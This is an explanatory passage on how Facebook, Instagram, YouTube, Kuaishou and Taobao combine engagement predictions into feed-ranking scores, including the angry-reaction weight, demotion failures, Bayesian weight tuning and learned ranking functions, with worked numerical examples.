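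Facebook's spokesman Andy Stone answered the Journal's report by saying that a ranking change was not the source of the world's divisions, many of which had been growing for decades. Facebook's data scientists had made the narrower claim that the weights gave publishers and parties a reason to post angrier material. Lars Backstrom, a vice president of engineering, came closer to answering that claim when he said that people would find ways to exploit any optimisation, and that Facebook had an integrity team to track down the problems and reduce them.

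### The angry reaction

Facebook added "love", "haha", "wow", "sad" and "angry" buttons in 2016. In 2017 it began to count each of them as five likes, on the theory that someone who takes the extra step of choosing an emoji feels more strongly than someone who taps "like". It told the news site Mashable only that reactions counted "a little more than likes". Merrill and Oremus found in the papers that Facebook tended to set high weights on new features it wanted people to adopt.

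A user who reacts to a post with an angry face may be angry about the event it describes, angry with the person who posted it, or unhappy to have seen it. Zuckerberg once publicly suggested that users could press "angry" to show that they disliked something, but this would have caused Facebook to show them more of it.

The weight came down in stages:

- In 2018 Facebook cut all five reactions from five likes to four.
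- In April 2019 it introduced a demotion for posts that drew a disproportionate number of angry reactions. Merrill and Oremus could not establish where Facebook used it or what it did.
- In 2020 it cut every reaction to 1.5 likes.
- In September 2020 it announced that "angry" would count for nothing, while "love" and "sad" would count for two likes each.

Staff had argued since July 2019 for giving different emojis different weights. Data scientists had found that angry reactions were "much more frequent" on low-quality political news, toxic political posts and false or anti-vaccine health claims. "Haha" and "wow" were also more common on toxic posts and misinformation. Supporters thought new weights would be an easier fix than identifying toxic comments. Others objected that anger is a "core human emotion", and that protest movements against corrupt regimes might depend on posts that make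 people angry. At the last minute, Facebook dropped a plan to change the weights worldwide. An employee later explained that "the voice of caution won out by not trying to distinguish different reaction types".

The argument that finally worked was based on research that found users consistently disliked getting angry reactions on their own posts, whether from friends or strangers. Public relations still played a part in choosing the exact weight. In a July 2020 proposal, which Metz quotes, staff wrote that they had talked to the communications department about whether a weight of 0 or 0.5 would be "more externally defendable".

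After Facebook cut the weight on "angry" to zero, its data scientists found that users got less misinformation, less "disturbing" content and less "graphic violence", while activity on the site stayed the same. Merrill and Oremus concluded that there had been no trade-off, but they don't give the size of any of these effects. Facebook also changed other parts of the metric at the same time. For example, it stopped counting single-character comments, which had been worth 15 likes each. The change to the angry weight may therefore not explain all of the improvement.

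Merrill and Oremus drew a stronger conclusion from the papers, writing that Facebook "for three years systematically amped up some of the worst of its platform". Facebook's data scientists had shown that angry reactions were more common on harmful posts, so a weight of five would certainly have given those posts some extra points. But angry reactions were rare. A 2020 document counted 429 million a week, against 11 billion "love" reactions and 63 billion likes. At five points for each reaction and one for each like, that comes to about 2.1 billion points from angry reactions, 55 billion from "love" reactions and 63 billion from likes. Angry reactions therefore supplied less than 2% of the points from these three buttons, even at their highest weight. They would have made a large difference only to posts that attracted an unusual number of them. A post with 1,000 likes and 2,000 angry reactions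 had 11,000 points at the old weight of five and 1,000 at the new weight of zero.

The 2019 finding also doesn't show that most posts that made people angry were harmful. It compared how often the angry emoji appeared on harmful and other posts, and it would hold even if most angry reactions were to accurate news. Reason (2021) pointed out that people might use the angry reaction on a video of police abuse, or on news of a data breach or a government crackdown on protesters in Hong Kong. Nobody at Facebook measured whether the weight made users angrier, although the Post's headline said that the formula "fostered rage". A better-supported reading is that the weight promoted some harmful posts, by an unknown amount, and that Facebook could remove it without a visible drop in activity.

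Facebook spokeswoman Dani Lever told the Post that the company was still working to understand which content creates negative experiences so that it could show less of it, including posts with a disproportionate number of angry reactions. She confirmed that the weight was still zero in October 2021. On a page about feed ranking, Meta now says that its system uses a predicted angry reaction to lower a post's distribution, whereas the reaction once raised it.

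### Scores too high to demote

Facebook tried to limit harmful posts by demoting them. When its models classified a post as harmful, the system could halve the post's score. The average post scored a few hundred, so halving usually worked. A harmful post at 400 would drop to 200 and fall behind an ordinary one at 300.

In 2019 a data scientist discovered that scores had no upper limit and that a few posts reached as much as a billion. Halving such a score would still have left the post at the top of anybody's feed, and a 90% cut would have left it at 100 million. Demotions therefore had the least effect on the posts that spread fastest. "Scary thought: civic demotions not working," an employee wrote, referring to demotions of political content.

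Some of the multipliers that raised scores were also very large. To encourage live streaming, Facebook let the multiplier on live video go as high as 600. According to an internal document, this helped cause "ultra-rapid virality for several low quality viral videos". After the riot at the US Capitol on January 6, 2021, the company capped the multiplier at 60 as part of emergency measures it called "Break the Glass". If the multiplier applied to the whole score, a live video that would otherwise have scored 300 could have scored up to 180,000 before the cap and 18,000 after it. Halving the capped score would still leave 9,000, thirty times the score of a similar post that was not live.

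Merrill and Oremus report no measured effect from the cap. Facebook did not answer their questions about live video, and their story includes no company response about the uncapped scores. Facebook discussed emergency measures in general in a memo answering its critics. It said it rolled them back only when careful analysis showed that conditions were returning to normal, and that it had kept some permanently, such as not recommending political groups. The memo also denied that the company profits from polarisation.

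Demotions later failed again for a different reason. In October 2021 engineers noticed that posts the system should have demoted were sometimes getting boosts of up to 30%. Protocol's *Facebook boosted harmful posts due to 'massive ranking failure' bug* (2022), which draws on reporting by The Verge, traces the problem to a bug from 2019. Joe Osborne, a Meta spokesman, said that the bug made no significant lasting difference to how much problematic content reached users, because very few posts are eligible for promotion or demotion. Fortune (2022) noted that he gave no data.

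### Removing the prediction of reshares

Many staff thought reshares were a bigger problem than emojis. Researchers wrote that misinformation, toxicity and violent content were "inordinately prevalent among reshares", and data scientists concluded that the heavy weighting of reshared material had made angry voices louder. In April 2019 a data scientist proposed reducing the spread of "deep reshares", which reach people who are neither friends nor followers of the original poster. Facebook then looked at downstream MSI, the term that raised a post's score for the comments and shares it was predicted to collect as people reshared it. Early tests showed that weakening the term for political and health posts reduced the spread of false content, and Facebook removed it for those two categories in the spring of 2020.

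Anna Stepanov, who led a team working on these problems, proposed to Zuckerberg that Facebook extend the change to other content. She wrote in April 2020 that he was open to testing the idea but had said, "We wouldn't launch if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact." This condition made the reform very hard to pass, because MSI counted hostile reshares and comments as well as friendly ones, so preventing the hostile ones would lower it.

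The limit to political and health posts also required a learned model, called a classifier, to recognise them. Facebook's *Big Levers Ranking Experiment*, an undated announcement from the papers, explains that the political classifier missed many posts in countries that the company considered at risk of violence. Staff therefore planned to test three changes that did not depend on what a post was about. The first slowed down posts moving quickly from resharer to resharer. The second lowered the ranking of reshares of reshares, which had already reduced inflammatory content in Sri Lanka and Ethiopia. The third removed the downstream share prediction for all posts. The experiment was to run for a month in most of the highest-risk countries outside the United States, with 1% in a control group and 3% divided among the test conditions. Staff planned to measure inflammatory content, misinformation,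 MSI and the number of sessions.

The team thought such changes were easier to defend because Facebook would be altering how posts spread without judging individual posts. They were also easier to carry out, since an engineer can delete a term from a formula everywhere at once, while a rule for political posts depends on how well a model identifies them.

In August 2021 Facebook announced that it was gradually expanding tests that put less emphasis on how likely people were to comment on or share political posts. Backstrom explained that for sensitive subjects such as politics, the downsides of relying on engagement outweighed the benefits. However, Meta's ranking page still lists a prediction of how many extra comments, shares and likes a post will get if the person shares it.

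### What the weights achieved

The 2018 change moved the feed in the direction Facebook wanted. In tests that August, it slowed the decline in comments and mostly raised the number of people who used Facebook each day. In November 2019, researchers reviewing the change called it "beneficial for most metrics". Publishers got less traffic, as the company had warned. ABC News lost 12% of its traffic in the first half of 2018 and Breitbart lost 46%, but there was no comparison group, so other causes may have contributed.

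The weights had different effects in different countries. By April 2018 they were reducing the number of daily users on Android phones in India, and by September Facebook was using a mix of meaningful social interactions (MSI) and more video in 11 countries. Early in 2019 the ranking team decided that MSI was no longer an effective way to increase visits. Facebook has since made more targeted changes to the ranking of particular kinds of content. *Changes to the Facebook Algorithm Decreased News Visibility Between 2021-2024*, a 2025 study, links a series of decisions against news and political posts to a fall in how much news people saw.

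Zuckerberg had promised that people's time on Facebook would become more valuable. The best evidence on this comes from surveys that Facebook's data scientists ran repeatedly in the summer of 2018, in which many users felt that their feeds had got worse. People did find posts from close connections more trustworthy and meaningful than posts from distant acquaintances, but according to Hagey and Horwitz, the weight on comments and reshares more than offset that benefit. It is also unclear whether people spent less time on Facebook. The August tests found that time on the platform fell, as Zuckerberg had predicted, but the 2019 review found that people spent more time looking at the News Feed in 2018. Both could be true, since the News Feed is only part of Facebook. The company has since put more emphasis on surveys, and it now predicts, among other things, whether a person will find a post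 "worth your time".

Facebook's staff could foresee the problem with anger without understanding the predictors. Before the launch, an employee asked on an internal message board whether weighting reactions at five times a like would fill the News Feed with more controversial than agreeable posts, and a colleague answered that it was possible (Nieman Lab, 2021). Nobody could say in advance how large the effect would be, or which publishers and parties would change what they posted. James Barnes, who left the company in 2019, told the Journal that the platform had become so complex that Facebook didn't understand how the change might backfire.

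Some of the worst surprises were in the part of the system that people could read. The failed demotions came from ordinary multiplication, and an engineer with a list of the highest scores could have found the problem without examining a neural network. Facebook once had an internal tool that helped staff understand why a post ranked where it did. *Here's What the Facebook Papers Say About the Ranking Algorithms*, by Cameron, Wodinsky and DeGeurin, lists a post by an employee who missed the tool, titled "Understand This Post's Ranking — How I Miss Thee!" Outsiders can read Meta's *Facebook Feed AI system*, updated in June 2026, which describes the predictions that go into the feed and some of the data behind them but gives no weights.

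## How Instagram and other Meta products tune their weights

Facebook's staff had little more than a month to set their first weights for meaningful social interactions, and they spent the next three years revising them. Meta's engineers now often use software to search for good weights by proposing settings and testing them on live users. Staff still write the formula, choose the metric to raise and decide which other metrics must not fall.

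### Formulas with plus and minus terms

Instagram's Explore page shows people public posts from across the site. Meta has published the form of its value model without the weights:

value = (click weight × P(click)) + (like weight × P(like)) − (see-less weight × P(see less)) + …

"See less" is a request for fewer posts like the one shown. Suppose a landscape photo has a 30% chance of a click, a 5% chance of a like and a 0.1% chance of a "see less" request. A prank clip has a 35% chance of a click, the same chance of a like and a 0.4% chance of a "see less" request. With invented weights of 1 for a click, 2 for a like and −50 for a "see less" request, the photo scores 0.30 + 0.10 − 0.05 = 0.35 and the clip scores 0.35 + 0.10 − 0.20 = 0.25. Without the "see less" term, the clip would lead by 0.45 to 0.40. Because "see less" requests are so rare, the penalty must be above about 17 for the photo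 to rank first.

Instagram has also used a product. In August 2020 it began to place Suggested Posts, from accounts the person does not follow, at the end of the main feed. Instagram's *Designing a Constrained Exploration System* (2020) gives this formula for them:

value = P(like)^(like weight) × (1 − P(not interested))^(see-less weight)

The weights are exponents, as they probably were in YouTube's "weighted multiplication". The second factor is the chance that the person will not mark the post "not interested". If the photo has a 0.1% chance of being marked and the clip has a 0.4% chance, the factors are 0.999 and 0.996, which hardly differ. Raised to the power of 100, they become 0.90 and 0.67. So an exponent of 100 here doesn't mean that a "not interested" mark counts a hundred times as much as a like.

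Formulas used in production also contain rules. Letham and Bakshy (2019), in *Bayesian Optimization for Policy Search via Online-Offline Experimentation*, describe the value model of Facebook's News Feed as a collection of weights and rules that apply extra weights under certain conditions. Such a rule might count a predicted share twice if the item is a video. In SilverTorch, a Meta retrieval system, engineers write the formula in a structured text format with pre-defined conditions, and the software applies it to many items at once on graphics processors.

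SilverTorch applies its formula at retrieval, where companies had mostly avoided combining several predictions because each one needed its own search of the pool, which added computation. The test model that Xue and colleagues used ran twelve searches per person in a single batch. Adding the scoring network and the formula cut the system's capacity from 1,210 to 771 requests a second, but retrieval found more of the items it was supposed to find. Xue and colleagues also wanted retrieval to agree better with the later ranking stages, since a new weight in the final formula has no effect on posts that retrieval has already dropped.

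### From a candidate weight to a launch

Suppose a team wants more replies and proposes raising the reply weight from 5 to 7. Before running an A/B test of the new weight, the team chooses a goal metric and sets a limit on how far each of several other metrics, which engineers call constraints or counter-metrics, may fall. In Letham and Bakshy's example, a team raises a measure of meaningful interactions while protecting other measures of engagement. If the goal metric rises and the others stay within their limits, the team can launch the new weight for everybody.

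Setting the right limits is hard. Feng, Daulton and colleagues (2025), Meta engineers who build the company's testing tools, report in *Experimenting, Fast and Slow* that people new to the tools commonly leave out a counter-metric, a metric to protect while improving another. For instance, an engineer who asks only for better video quality may end up with a system that uploads every video at high quality, even over poor connections, so that many uploads fail.

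A setting's effect can change during a test because people react to novelty and then get used to it, and because the most active users enter the test first. Feng and colleagues plot the effects of three settings of a retrieval system at Meta over about two weeks. The setting that was best on the first day was no longer best a week later, when the effects had settled. Many tests therefore need weeks, which in practice leaves time for only two to four rounds, although each round can compare 8 to 64 settings.

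Meta's teams have a strong incentive to keep tuning because it helps them meet their twice-yearly targets. Feng and colleagues report that their method leads to more than 30 major launches a year on average, covering weights and other settings, and that these launches supply a significant part of the improvement the targets require. A team that meets its target by raising a metric has little reason to ask whether the metric is a good proxy.

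### Searching many weights with few tests

Testing just three values for each of 13 weights would take 3¹³, or about 1.6 million, settings. A single live test may need millions of people, because changes in the metrics are small compared with the normal variation between users. Bayesian optimisation instead tests a few settings, fits a statistical model that predicts the results of the others, and uses the predictions to choose what to test next. Letham and Bakshy used it to tune 13 parameters of Facebook's News Feed formula at once, aiming to raise one metric while protecting three others.

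They began with 20 settings of the weights, spread evenly over the allowed range, and tested them on live users. They tried another 100 in a simulator, which replayed past visits to the feed with different weights. To estimate total comments, for example, the simulator took the posts that would have ranked highest on each visit and added up their predicted chances of getting a comment.

The software then fitted a Gaussian process, a model that assumes similar settings have similar effects. If reply weights of 5 and 7 changed comments by 0.2% and 0.4%, the model might predict about 0.3% for a weight of 6, with a narrow margin of error. For a weight of 20, the margin would be much wider. In the experiment, the model covered all 13 parameters together and predicted each metric separately.

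To choose the next settings, the software calculated how much each one could be expected to improve on the best so far. Ignoring measurement noise, the quantity is:

expected improvement = E[max(0, gain − best gain so far)] × P(every limit holds)

E is the average over the outcomes the model predicts, weighted by their probability. Suppose the best gain so far is zero. The model predicts with near certainty that setting P would gain 0.10%, so P's expected improvement is 0.10%. It predicts no gain on average for setting Q, but with a standard deviation of 0.5%. Since a loss counts as zero, Q's expected improvement is about 0.20%, so Q is the better one to test. If Q has only a 40% chance of respecting the limits, its expected improvement is multiplied by 0.4 to give 0.08%, and P goes first. The software thus balances testing uncertain settings against refining ones that already work.

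In each of two rounds, the software picked 30 promising settings, ran them in the simulator, updated its predictions and tested about ten of the best on live users.

| Stage | Settings simulated | Settings tested live |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 100 | 20 |
| First round | 30 | 10 |
| Second round | 30 | 10 |
| Total | 160 | 40 |

Most of the starting settings broke at least one limit, and none of the others beat staff's existing hand-tuned weights. The two later rounds found settings that raised the goal metric significantly and stayed within all three limits. Four other searches, over 10 to 20 parameters, also succeeded with 40 to 50 live tests each. Letham and Bakshy call the main result typical of their "successful optimizations", so we can't tell from that description how often a search fails.

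The simulator tended to exaggerate effects, and its errors grew as settings moved further from the current ones, so it would have been a poor guide by itself. But its results rose and fell with the live ones, so the software could learn to correct them. In a wider check on 99 metrics from 11 experiments, predictions based on 20 live tests alone were little better than guessing the average for most metrics. Adding 100 simulated settings made the predictions useful. However, the simulator relies on the same predictors that rank the feed, so if they overrate some kind of post, it will too, and only live tests can expose that error.

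Explore's engineers found that searching for weights with live experiments could take more than a month. When they have enough records of past experiments, they can learn how changes in recorded data translate into changes in live metrics, and try out weights in hours. This works only if the recorded and live changes are strongly correlated. Feng and colleagues keep one group of settings running for about two weeks while they run a series of shorter tests alongside it. Their software learns how early results relate to later ones, then uses that relationship to predict how settings will perform after only a few days or hours of testing. Four rounds fit into the time of one, and the company saves over 60% of the testing resources. The method also beat sequential testing in simulations based on real experiments with 7 and 10 parameters of the Instagram Feed value model.

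### Why weights go out of date

This tuning finds weights that suit the current predictors. In the earlier example, with weights of 1 for a like and 5 for a reply, post A scored 0.11 and post B scored 0.09. If retraining doubles every reply estimate, B ranks first even though the weights are unchanged.

The new estimates may well be the accurate ones. If the old predictor gave half the true chance of a reply, the weight of 5 chosen through testing was the best one for predictions that were too low. A more accurate predictor can therefore make the feed worse until someone retunes the weight.

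If the retrained model doubled every reply estimate, halving the reply weight from 5 to 2.5 would restore the old scores exactly. This would not work if the model doubled reply estimates only for videos. Suppose that before the retraining, a video, B, had a 0.04 chance of a like and a 0.010 chance of a reply, while a photo, C, had a 0.05 chance of a like and a 0.010 chance of a reply. C used to beat B by 0.10 to 0.09. With the weight at 2.5, B would score 0.09 again, but C would drop to 0.05 + 0.025 = 0.075. To put C back in front, staff would have to cut the reply weight below 1, and replies to photos would then count for less than a fifth of what they did before.

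The product form only partly protects the ranking from changes in the scale of the predictions. In Suggested Posts, doubling the like predictions doesn't change the order, but doubling the "not interested" predictions can, because the formula uses one minus the prediction. With an exponent of 100, this doubling lowers the photo's factor from 0.90 to 0.82 and the clip's from 0.67 to 0.45. Instagram's engineers wrote that they frequently calibrated the models to a standard distribution and frequently tuned the weights.

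*Learned Ranking Function* (Wu, Chang and colleagues, 2024) reports that YouTube often had to search for new weights after adding an input or redesigning the network. One change to the network's design moved a secondary metric by 13.15% with fixed weights, but by 1.46% when software adjusted the weights during training. LinkedIn's engineers, quoted in The Morning Paper's *Online parameter selection for web-based ranking problems* (2018), wrote that developers used to spend days re-estimating weights after every significant drift.

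Meta's models change often. If Explore's models retrain every hour, they retrain over 700 times during a month-long search for weights. Most of these updates probably change little, since each adds only the newest data, but engineers also replace inputs and whole networks. Meta's *Facebook Reels AI system*, a public description updated in June 2026, states that the models and their inputs "change frequently". Instagram has also added many more models, which made it harder to keep them all up to a minimum standard, according to Meta's *Journey to 1000 models* (2025).

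### Predictors trained on survey answers

Tuning a weight can't fix a poor proxy, so Meta has also changed what it predicts. After some videos on Facebook Reels, the short-video feed, the company asks a random share of viewers, "To what extent does this video match your interests?" They answer on a scale from 1 to 5. Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) compares these answers with the company's existing rules for guessing people's interests. Only 48.3% of the videos that the rules identified as good matches were good matches according to the viewers.

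The engineers built a small model instead of training a large network on the answers, because thousands a day are very few for a service of that size. The small model takes the main network's predictions, along with some information about the viewer and the video, and estimates the chance that the viewer would say the video matched their interests. Of the videos it labels as matches, 63.2% are true matches. It finds 66.1% of all true matches, up from 45.4%. The estimate enters the final value formula as one more term, which modestly raises videos with a high chance of a match and lowers those with a low one.

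Meta researchers tried a different question on a large video feed that they don't name. In *Retentive Relevance* (2026), Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues asked people how likely they were to return to the app for more posts like the one they had just seen. They collected 63,708 answers in 18 countries and tested whether these helped predict who would come back the next day. Adding the answer to a model that already used each person's past activity raised its accuracy from 78% to 83%. Asking whether the video was worth the person's time made no significant difference, and neither did the question about interests that Facebook Reels uses.

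Those two questions may still measure something valuable, since a person can enjoy a video and not open the app the next day. But the finding shows that different questions about what people value measure different things, so staff choose a proxy when they choose the question. Asking about return visits gives the proxy closest to the company's own interests.

Bakhshi and colleagues trained a simple model to predict the answers and added its output, p, to the existing ranking score:

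- If p is above 0.76, the video gains a fixed bonus, α.
- If p is below 0.38, it loses β × (0.38 − p).
- Anything in between keeps its old score.

The engineers chose the cut-offs so that about 80% of the model's confident positive predictions, and about 60% of its negative ones, would be right. With invented values of 0.02 for α and 0.1 for β, video A, which scores 0.11 and has a p of 0.20, loses 0.018 and drops to 0.092, while video B, which scores 0.09 and has a p of 0.80, rises to 0.11 and ranks first. A video with a p of 0.75 gets no bonus, while one with 0.77 gets the same bonus as one with 0.99.

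Both survey models take predicted engagement as an input, so they work partly like a second value model that learns from survey answers how much a predicted like or share should count. If a retrained like predictor doubles its estimates, it will therefore disturb the survey model as well as the main sum. Both teams also corrected for some people being more likely than others to answer surveys. Bakhshi and colleagues did so by age, region and past activity, but such a correction can't remove differences that the company doesn't record.

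Instagram can ask for a similar judgement with an "Interested" button below a reel. One of the predictions in Meta's *Instagram Reels Chaining AI system* is how likely a person is to click that button if the app shows it.

### Steering at Meta

Meta reports that the interest prediction changed the mix of videos on Facebook Reels as intended, with more niche, high-quality videos and fewer shown because of their general popularity, but it gives no figures. The engineers had a predictor of roughly what they wanted, as YouTube's did when they demoted borderline videos. The published accounts of searches over ordinary weights are less informative because they give changes in metrics but not which posts rose or fell.

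Viewers also seemed more satisfied. In A/B tests with over 10 million people, high survey ratings rose by 5.4%, low ratings fell by 6.84% and total engagement rose by 5.2%. The ratings are good evidence that videos matched people's interests better, but the engineers had trained the model on the same question, so the ratings don't show whether people were glad of the time they spent. The effects in Bakhshi and colleagues' 14-day test were smaller. Sessions per user rose by 0.03%, with a margin of error almost as large, while "not interested" responses fell by 2.6% and reported content by 1.36%. The researchers acknowledge that a two-week test can't show whether people benefit in the long run.

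Meta's staff can predict some effects of changing a weight without understanding the predictors. Letham and Bakshy checked their statistical model by hiding the result of each live test in turn and predicting it from the others, and the predictions were often accurate. Feng and colleagues say that plots from such models give engineers better intuitions about trade-offs than manual tuning did. However, these models forecast metrics, and the forecasts hold only near the settings already tested and until the predictors change. Explaining an individual result is harder. Meta designed the Reels survey model so that engineers can see which factors drive its estimates, but some of those factors are outputs of the main network.

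Staff are less involved in each choice when tests are faster. When a round lasts several days, people often review the goals and trade-offs before approving the next batch of settings. When it lasts a few hours, the software chooses every batch itself, and staff influence the search only through the goal and limits they wrote at the start.

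## Systems that learn the weights: YouTube, Kuaishou and an AI agent

Meta's searches produce one set of weights for everybody, and engineers have to search again when the predictors change. YouTube, Kuaishou and the Chinese shopping site Taobao have trained software to combine the predictions, in some cases differently for each person. Staff at these companies now choose what the software should aim for and how far it may adjust the weights, rather than choosing most of the weights themselves.

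### Why companies replace hand-set weights

Each added prediction multiplies the number of possible weight settings, and Kuaishou combines dozens of predictions. Bayesian optimisation tests only a tiny share of the settings, but Wu and colleagues, the YouTube engineers who built the Learned Ranking Function, write that the search still gets harder with every weight. This makes it difficult for engineers to add a signal, change a goal or try a more flexible formula.

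A single set of weights also has to serve everybody. *GRADE* (Hong, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes shoppers who move from browsing to choosing something to buy, sometimes within one visit. Suppose headphones A have a 10% chance of a click and a 1% chance of a purchase, and headphones B have 6% and 2%. If the click and purchase weights add up to 1, B ranks first only when the purchase weight is above 0.8. A purchase weight of 0.9 suits someone who is ready to buy, but 0.2 suits the same person ten minutes earlier, when they were still browsing.

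Most of the replacements use reinforcement learning, which trains software by scoring the results of its choices and making high-scoring choices more likely. Engineers define the score, called the reward.

### YouTube's Learned Ranking Function

YouTube used to rank videos with a formula whose weights came from Bayesian optimisation. The Learned Ranking Function replaced it, first for the suggestions beside a video, then for the home page and Shorts, YouTube's short-video feed. It uses small neural networks with roughly 10,000 parameters in total. Their inputs are a large model's predictions, such as the chance of a click or the watch time after one, along with facts about the viewer, such as demographics, and the video, such as its topic. The networks train continuously on the past few days of viewing from about 1% of traffic.

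The reward is the viewer's satisfaction with what they watched. The system counts later rewards as well as immediate ones, at a discount:

total = reward now + γ × next reward + γ² × the one after + …

With a discount factor (γ) of 0.9, a satisfying video two steps later counts 81% as much as one now. A video that leads to other satisfying videos can therefore outrank one that is slightly more satisfying itself.

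The networks also take account of the whole list. Wu and colleagues assume that a viewer reads it from the top and does one of three things at each video: click, skip to the next, or leave. The chance that the viewer clicks on the third video is then

(1 − click₁ − leave₁) × (1 − click₂ − leave₂) × click₃

Leaving the list isn't worthless to YouTube, since the viewer may go to the home page and find something there. The networks therefore estimate a video's "lift", which is the satisfaction to expect after a click minus the satisfaction to expect if the viewer leaves. Wu and colleagues prove that, for a single objective, the best order comes from sorting the videos by

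score = click / (click + leave) × lift

Suppose that on reaching video A, a viewer has a 10% chance of clicking and a 10% chance of leaving, and A's lift is 6 points. For video B the chances are 5% and 1%, and the lift is 5. Multiplying the click chance by the lift would put A first, by 0.60 to 0.25. The formula above puts B first, with about 4.2 to A's 3.0. The expected lift of the whole list is indeed higher with B first, at 0.25 + 0.94 × 0.60 = 0.814, than with A first, at 0.60 + 0.80 × 0.25 = 0.80. A drives away as many viewers as it attracts, so it does less damage in second place. The proof makes the simplifying assumption that what happens later depends only on the video clicked, not on the rest of the list.

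The ranker needs weights again when there is more than one objective. YouTube protects several secondary objectives, which Wu and colleagues don't name, and the system estimates a separate lift for each. The ranker adds the lifts up as lift₁ + w₂ × lift₂ + …, and software sets the weights. The system occasionally puts a random candidate at the top of a user's list. It uses these cases to measure the correlation between the combined lift and each secondary reward, then picks the smallest weights that keep every correlation at or above a minimum. If the minimum is 0.10 and a retrained network reaches only 0.08 with the old weight, the software raises the weight until the correlation is back at 0.10. This is why the secondary metric moved much less after the network's redesign than it had with fixed weights.

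The first live test used a simplified version that ranked by click chance times lift and kept fixed weights for the secondary objectives. It raised YouTube's measure of long-term satisfaction by 0.21% over the formula tuned by Bayesian optimisation, with an error range of 0.04% to 0.38%. Adding the chance of leaving raised the measure by a further 0.66%. The 0.21% gain is small, and it is the only direct comparison between a learned combination and one found by search. The larger gain came from better modelling of how people read a list, which a formula could also have used.

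Another test set the value of leaving to zero. Satisfaction from the suggestions beside videos rose by 0.2%, but satisfaction across YouTube fell by 0.46%, because the ranker kept viewers on one page when they would have been happier elsewhere on the site. All these gains are in the company's own satisfaction measure, which closely resembles the reward, and the experiments lasted only weeks. They are good evidence that the system optimizes its target better, but weaker evidence that viewers are happier.

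People at YouTube still define the reward and choose the secondary objectives. They also use live experiments to tune the settings that control the constraints, so some of the old search remains. *Learned Cross-Task Relationships in Multi-Task Models* (2026) describes the design still in use at YouTube, where a large model predicts clicks, saves and dismissals and passes the predictions to a policy that maximises a reward, for instance when deciding whether to send a notification.

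### Kuaishou's weights for each request

Kuaishou's engineers have published a long series of papers, including GRADE and SaFRO, on what they call multi-task fusion, the step that turns many predictions into one score. Almost all of the GRADE and SaFRO papers' authors work at Kuaishou, and the company tested both systems on its own users.

GRADE, which Hong and colleagues built for the search page of Kuaishou's marketplace, keeps the plain weighted sum but computes new weights for every request. A network produces the weights, which are positive and add up to 1, from the shopper's profile, past behaviour and search words. The network receives no information about the products.

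Training starts from a model fitted to past clicks and orders. The software then samples several sets of weights for the same request, gives each a reward and compares them within the group:

advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

If three sets of weights earn rewards of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, their advantages are about −1.2, 0 and +1.2, and training makes the third more likely. Comparing within a group helps because some requests would end in a purchase whatever the weights. The reward combines what the shopper did with the models' predictions, which fill in where people did nothing. It also includes rules that staff wrote to stop the software from putting nearly all the weight on one prediction. In live tests against established baselines, the click rate rose by 0.595% and orders by 1.568%, and Kuaishou launched the system for all marketplace searches.

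Zhou, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *SaFRO*, did something similar for video search, with a different formula:

score = w₁ × log(1 + prediction₁) + … + wₖ × log(1 + predictionₖ)

The logarithm hardly changes small probabilities (a prediction of 0.02 becomes 0.0198) but shrinks large quantities, so 120 seconds of viewing becomes 4.8 and 60 seconds becomes 4.1. The weights depend on the person and the search. They must sum to 1, within a small tolerance, and each has a minimum and a maximum, so no objective can dominate or be ignored.

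People click, like or watch at length about a tenth as often in Kuaishou's search as in its feed, so the engineers looked for signs of satisfaction beyond single videos. Their satisfaction reward is zero if the person follows up with a reworded version of the same search. Otherwise it is

α × e^(−g/T) + (1 − α) × (1 if the person returns the next day, 0 if not)

Here g is the time until the person's next search divided by that person's usual wait, and T controls how fast the first term fades. With α at 0.5 and T at 1 (both invented), someone who searches again in half the usual time and returns the next day gives a reward of 0.5 × 0.61 + 0.5 = 0.80. Zhou and colleagues support this choice with a correlation: people who keep using the app reword fewer searches and wait less between them. The reward will sometimes be wrong. For example, a viewer who enjoyed a video on sourdough and then searches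 for sourdough starters may count as dissatisfied. The full training reward also includes engagement. Zhou and colleagues report live gains in ranking quality and in the share of people who come back.

### A trained model in place of the formula

Other Kuaishou systems no longer use a formula. In EMER, a network compares all the candidates for a request and outputs the scores directly. *Uncertainty as Remedy* (2026) describes a short-video platform that had fully deployed EMER. It reports that adding a correction for unreliable signs of satisfaction improved every metric in a seven-day test.

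Kong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *UniRec*, replaced the formula at two stages of Kuaishou's recommendations, the light ranking of about 500 videos and the heavier ranking that follows. They first showed that copying weights from one stage to the other doesn't make their rankings agree. They gave the later stage a made-up formula with weights of 1.5 for clicks, 2.0 for likes and 3.0 for long views. In the earlier stage, they kept the click weight at 1.5 and tried every combination of like and long-view weights from 0 to 5, in steps of 0.1, on 10,000 requests. The combination that agreed best with the later stage was not 2.0 and 3.0. The two stages have different candidates and predictors, so the same weights produce different orders.

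UniRec's networks learn from pairs of videos. For each pair, every prediction votes for the video it rates higher, and each vote has a weight. If E⁺ is the total for the first video, E⁻ the total for the second, and d the first video's score minus the second's, training tries to reduce

E⁺ × log(1 + e^(−d)) + E⁻ × log(1 + e^d)

Suppose the votes count 1 for clicks, 2 for likes and 3 for long views, and the first video leads on likes and long views while the second leads on clicks. Then E⁺ is 5 and E⁻ is 1, and for this pair alone the best gap d is log(5/1), or about 1.6. The votes depend only on which prediction is higher, so doubling all of the like predictor's estimates doesn't change them. The doubling still disturbs the live scores until the networks adapt, because the networks take the predictions as inputs. Training also uses what people did with the videos they saw, and it teaches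 the earlier stage to follow the later stage's order.

On a public dataset from Kuaishou, Kong and colleagues compared UniRec with a weighted sum that used learned weights. UniRec ranked a video that a person acted on above one they ignored 63.3% of the time, against 61.1% for the sum. A nine-week live test on 5% of traffic then compared UniRec with Kuaishou's existing fusion system. In the final week, total watch time was up by 0.675%, likes by 2.367% and active users by 0.189%. The gain in time on the app held steady over the nine weeks, which is long for such a test. Because the test compared UniRec with the system already in production, it doesn't measure the gain over hand-set weights.

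### Taobao's exponents and the agent that sets them

Taobao, which belongs to Alibaba, ranks products by multiplying predictions raised to powers, as Instagram did for Suggested Posts. Liu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *MARS Technical Report*, give the formula:

score = P(click)^a × P(purchase after a click)^b × price^c

The defaults at the main ranking stage of one shopping section are 1.13 for a, 1.00 for b and 0.10 for c. The price exponent, c, slightly favours expensive products. If all else is equal, a product that costs ten times as much scores about 1.26 (10^0.1) times as high.

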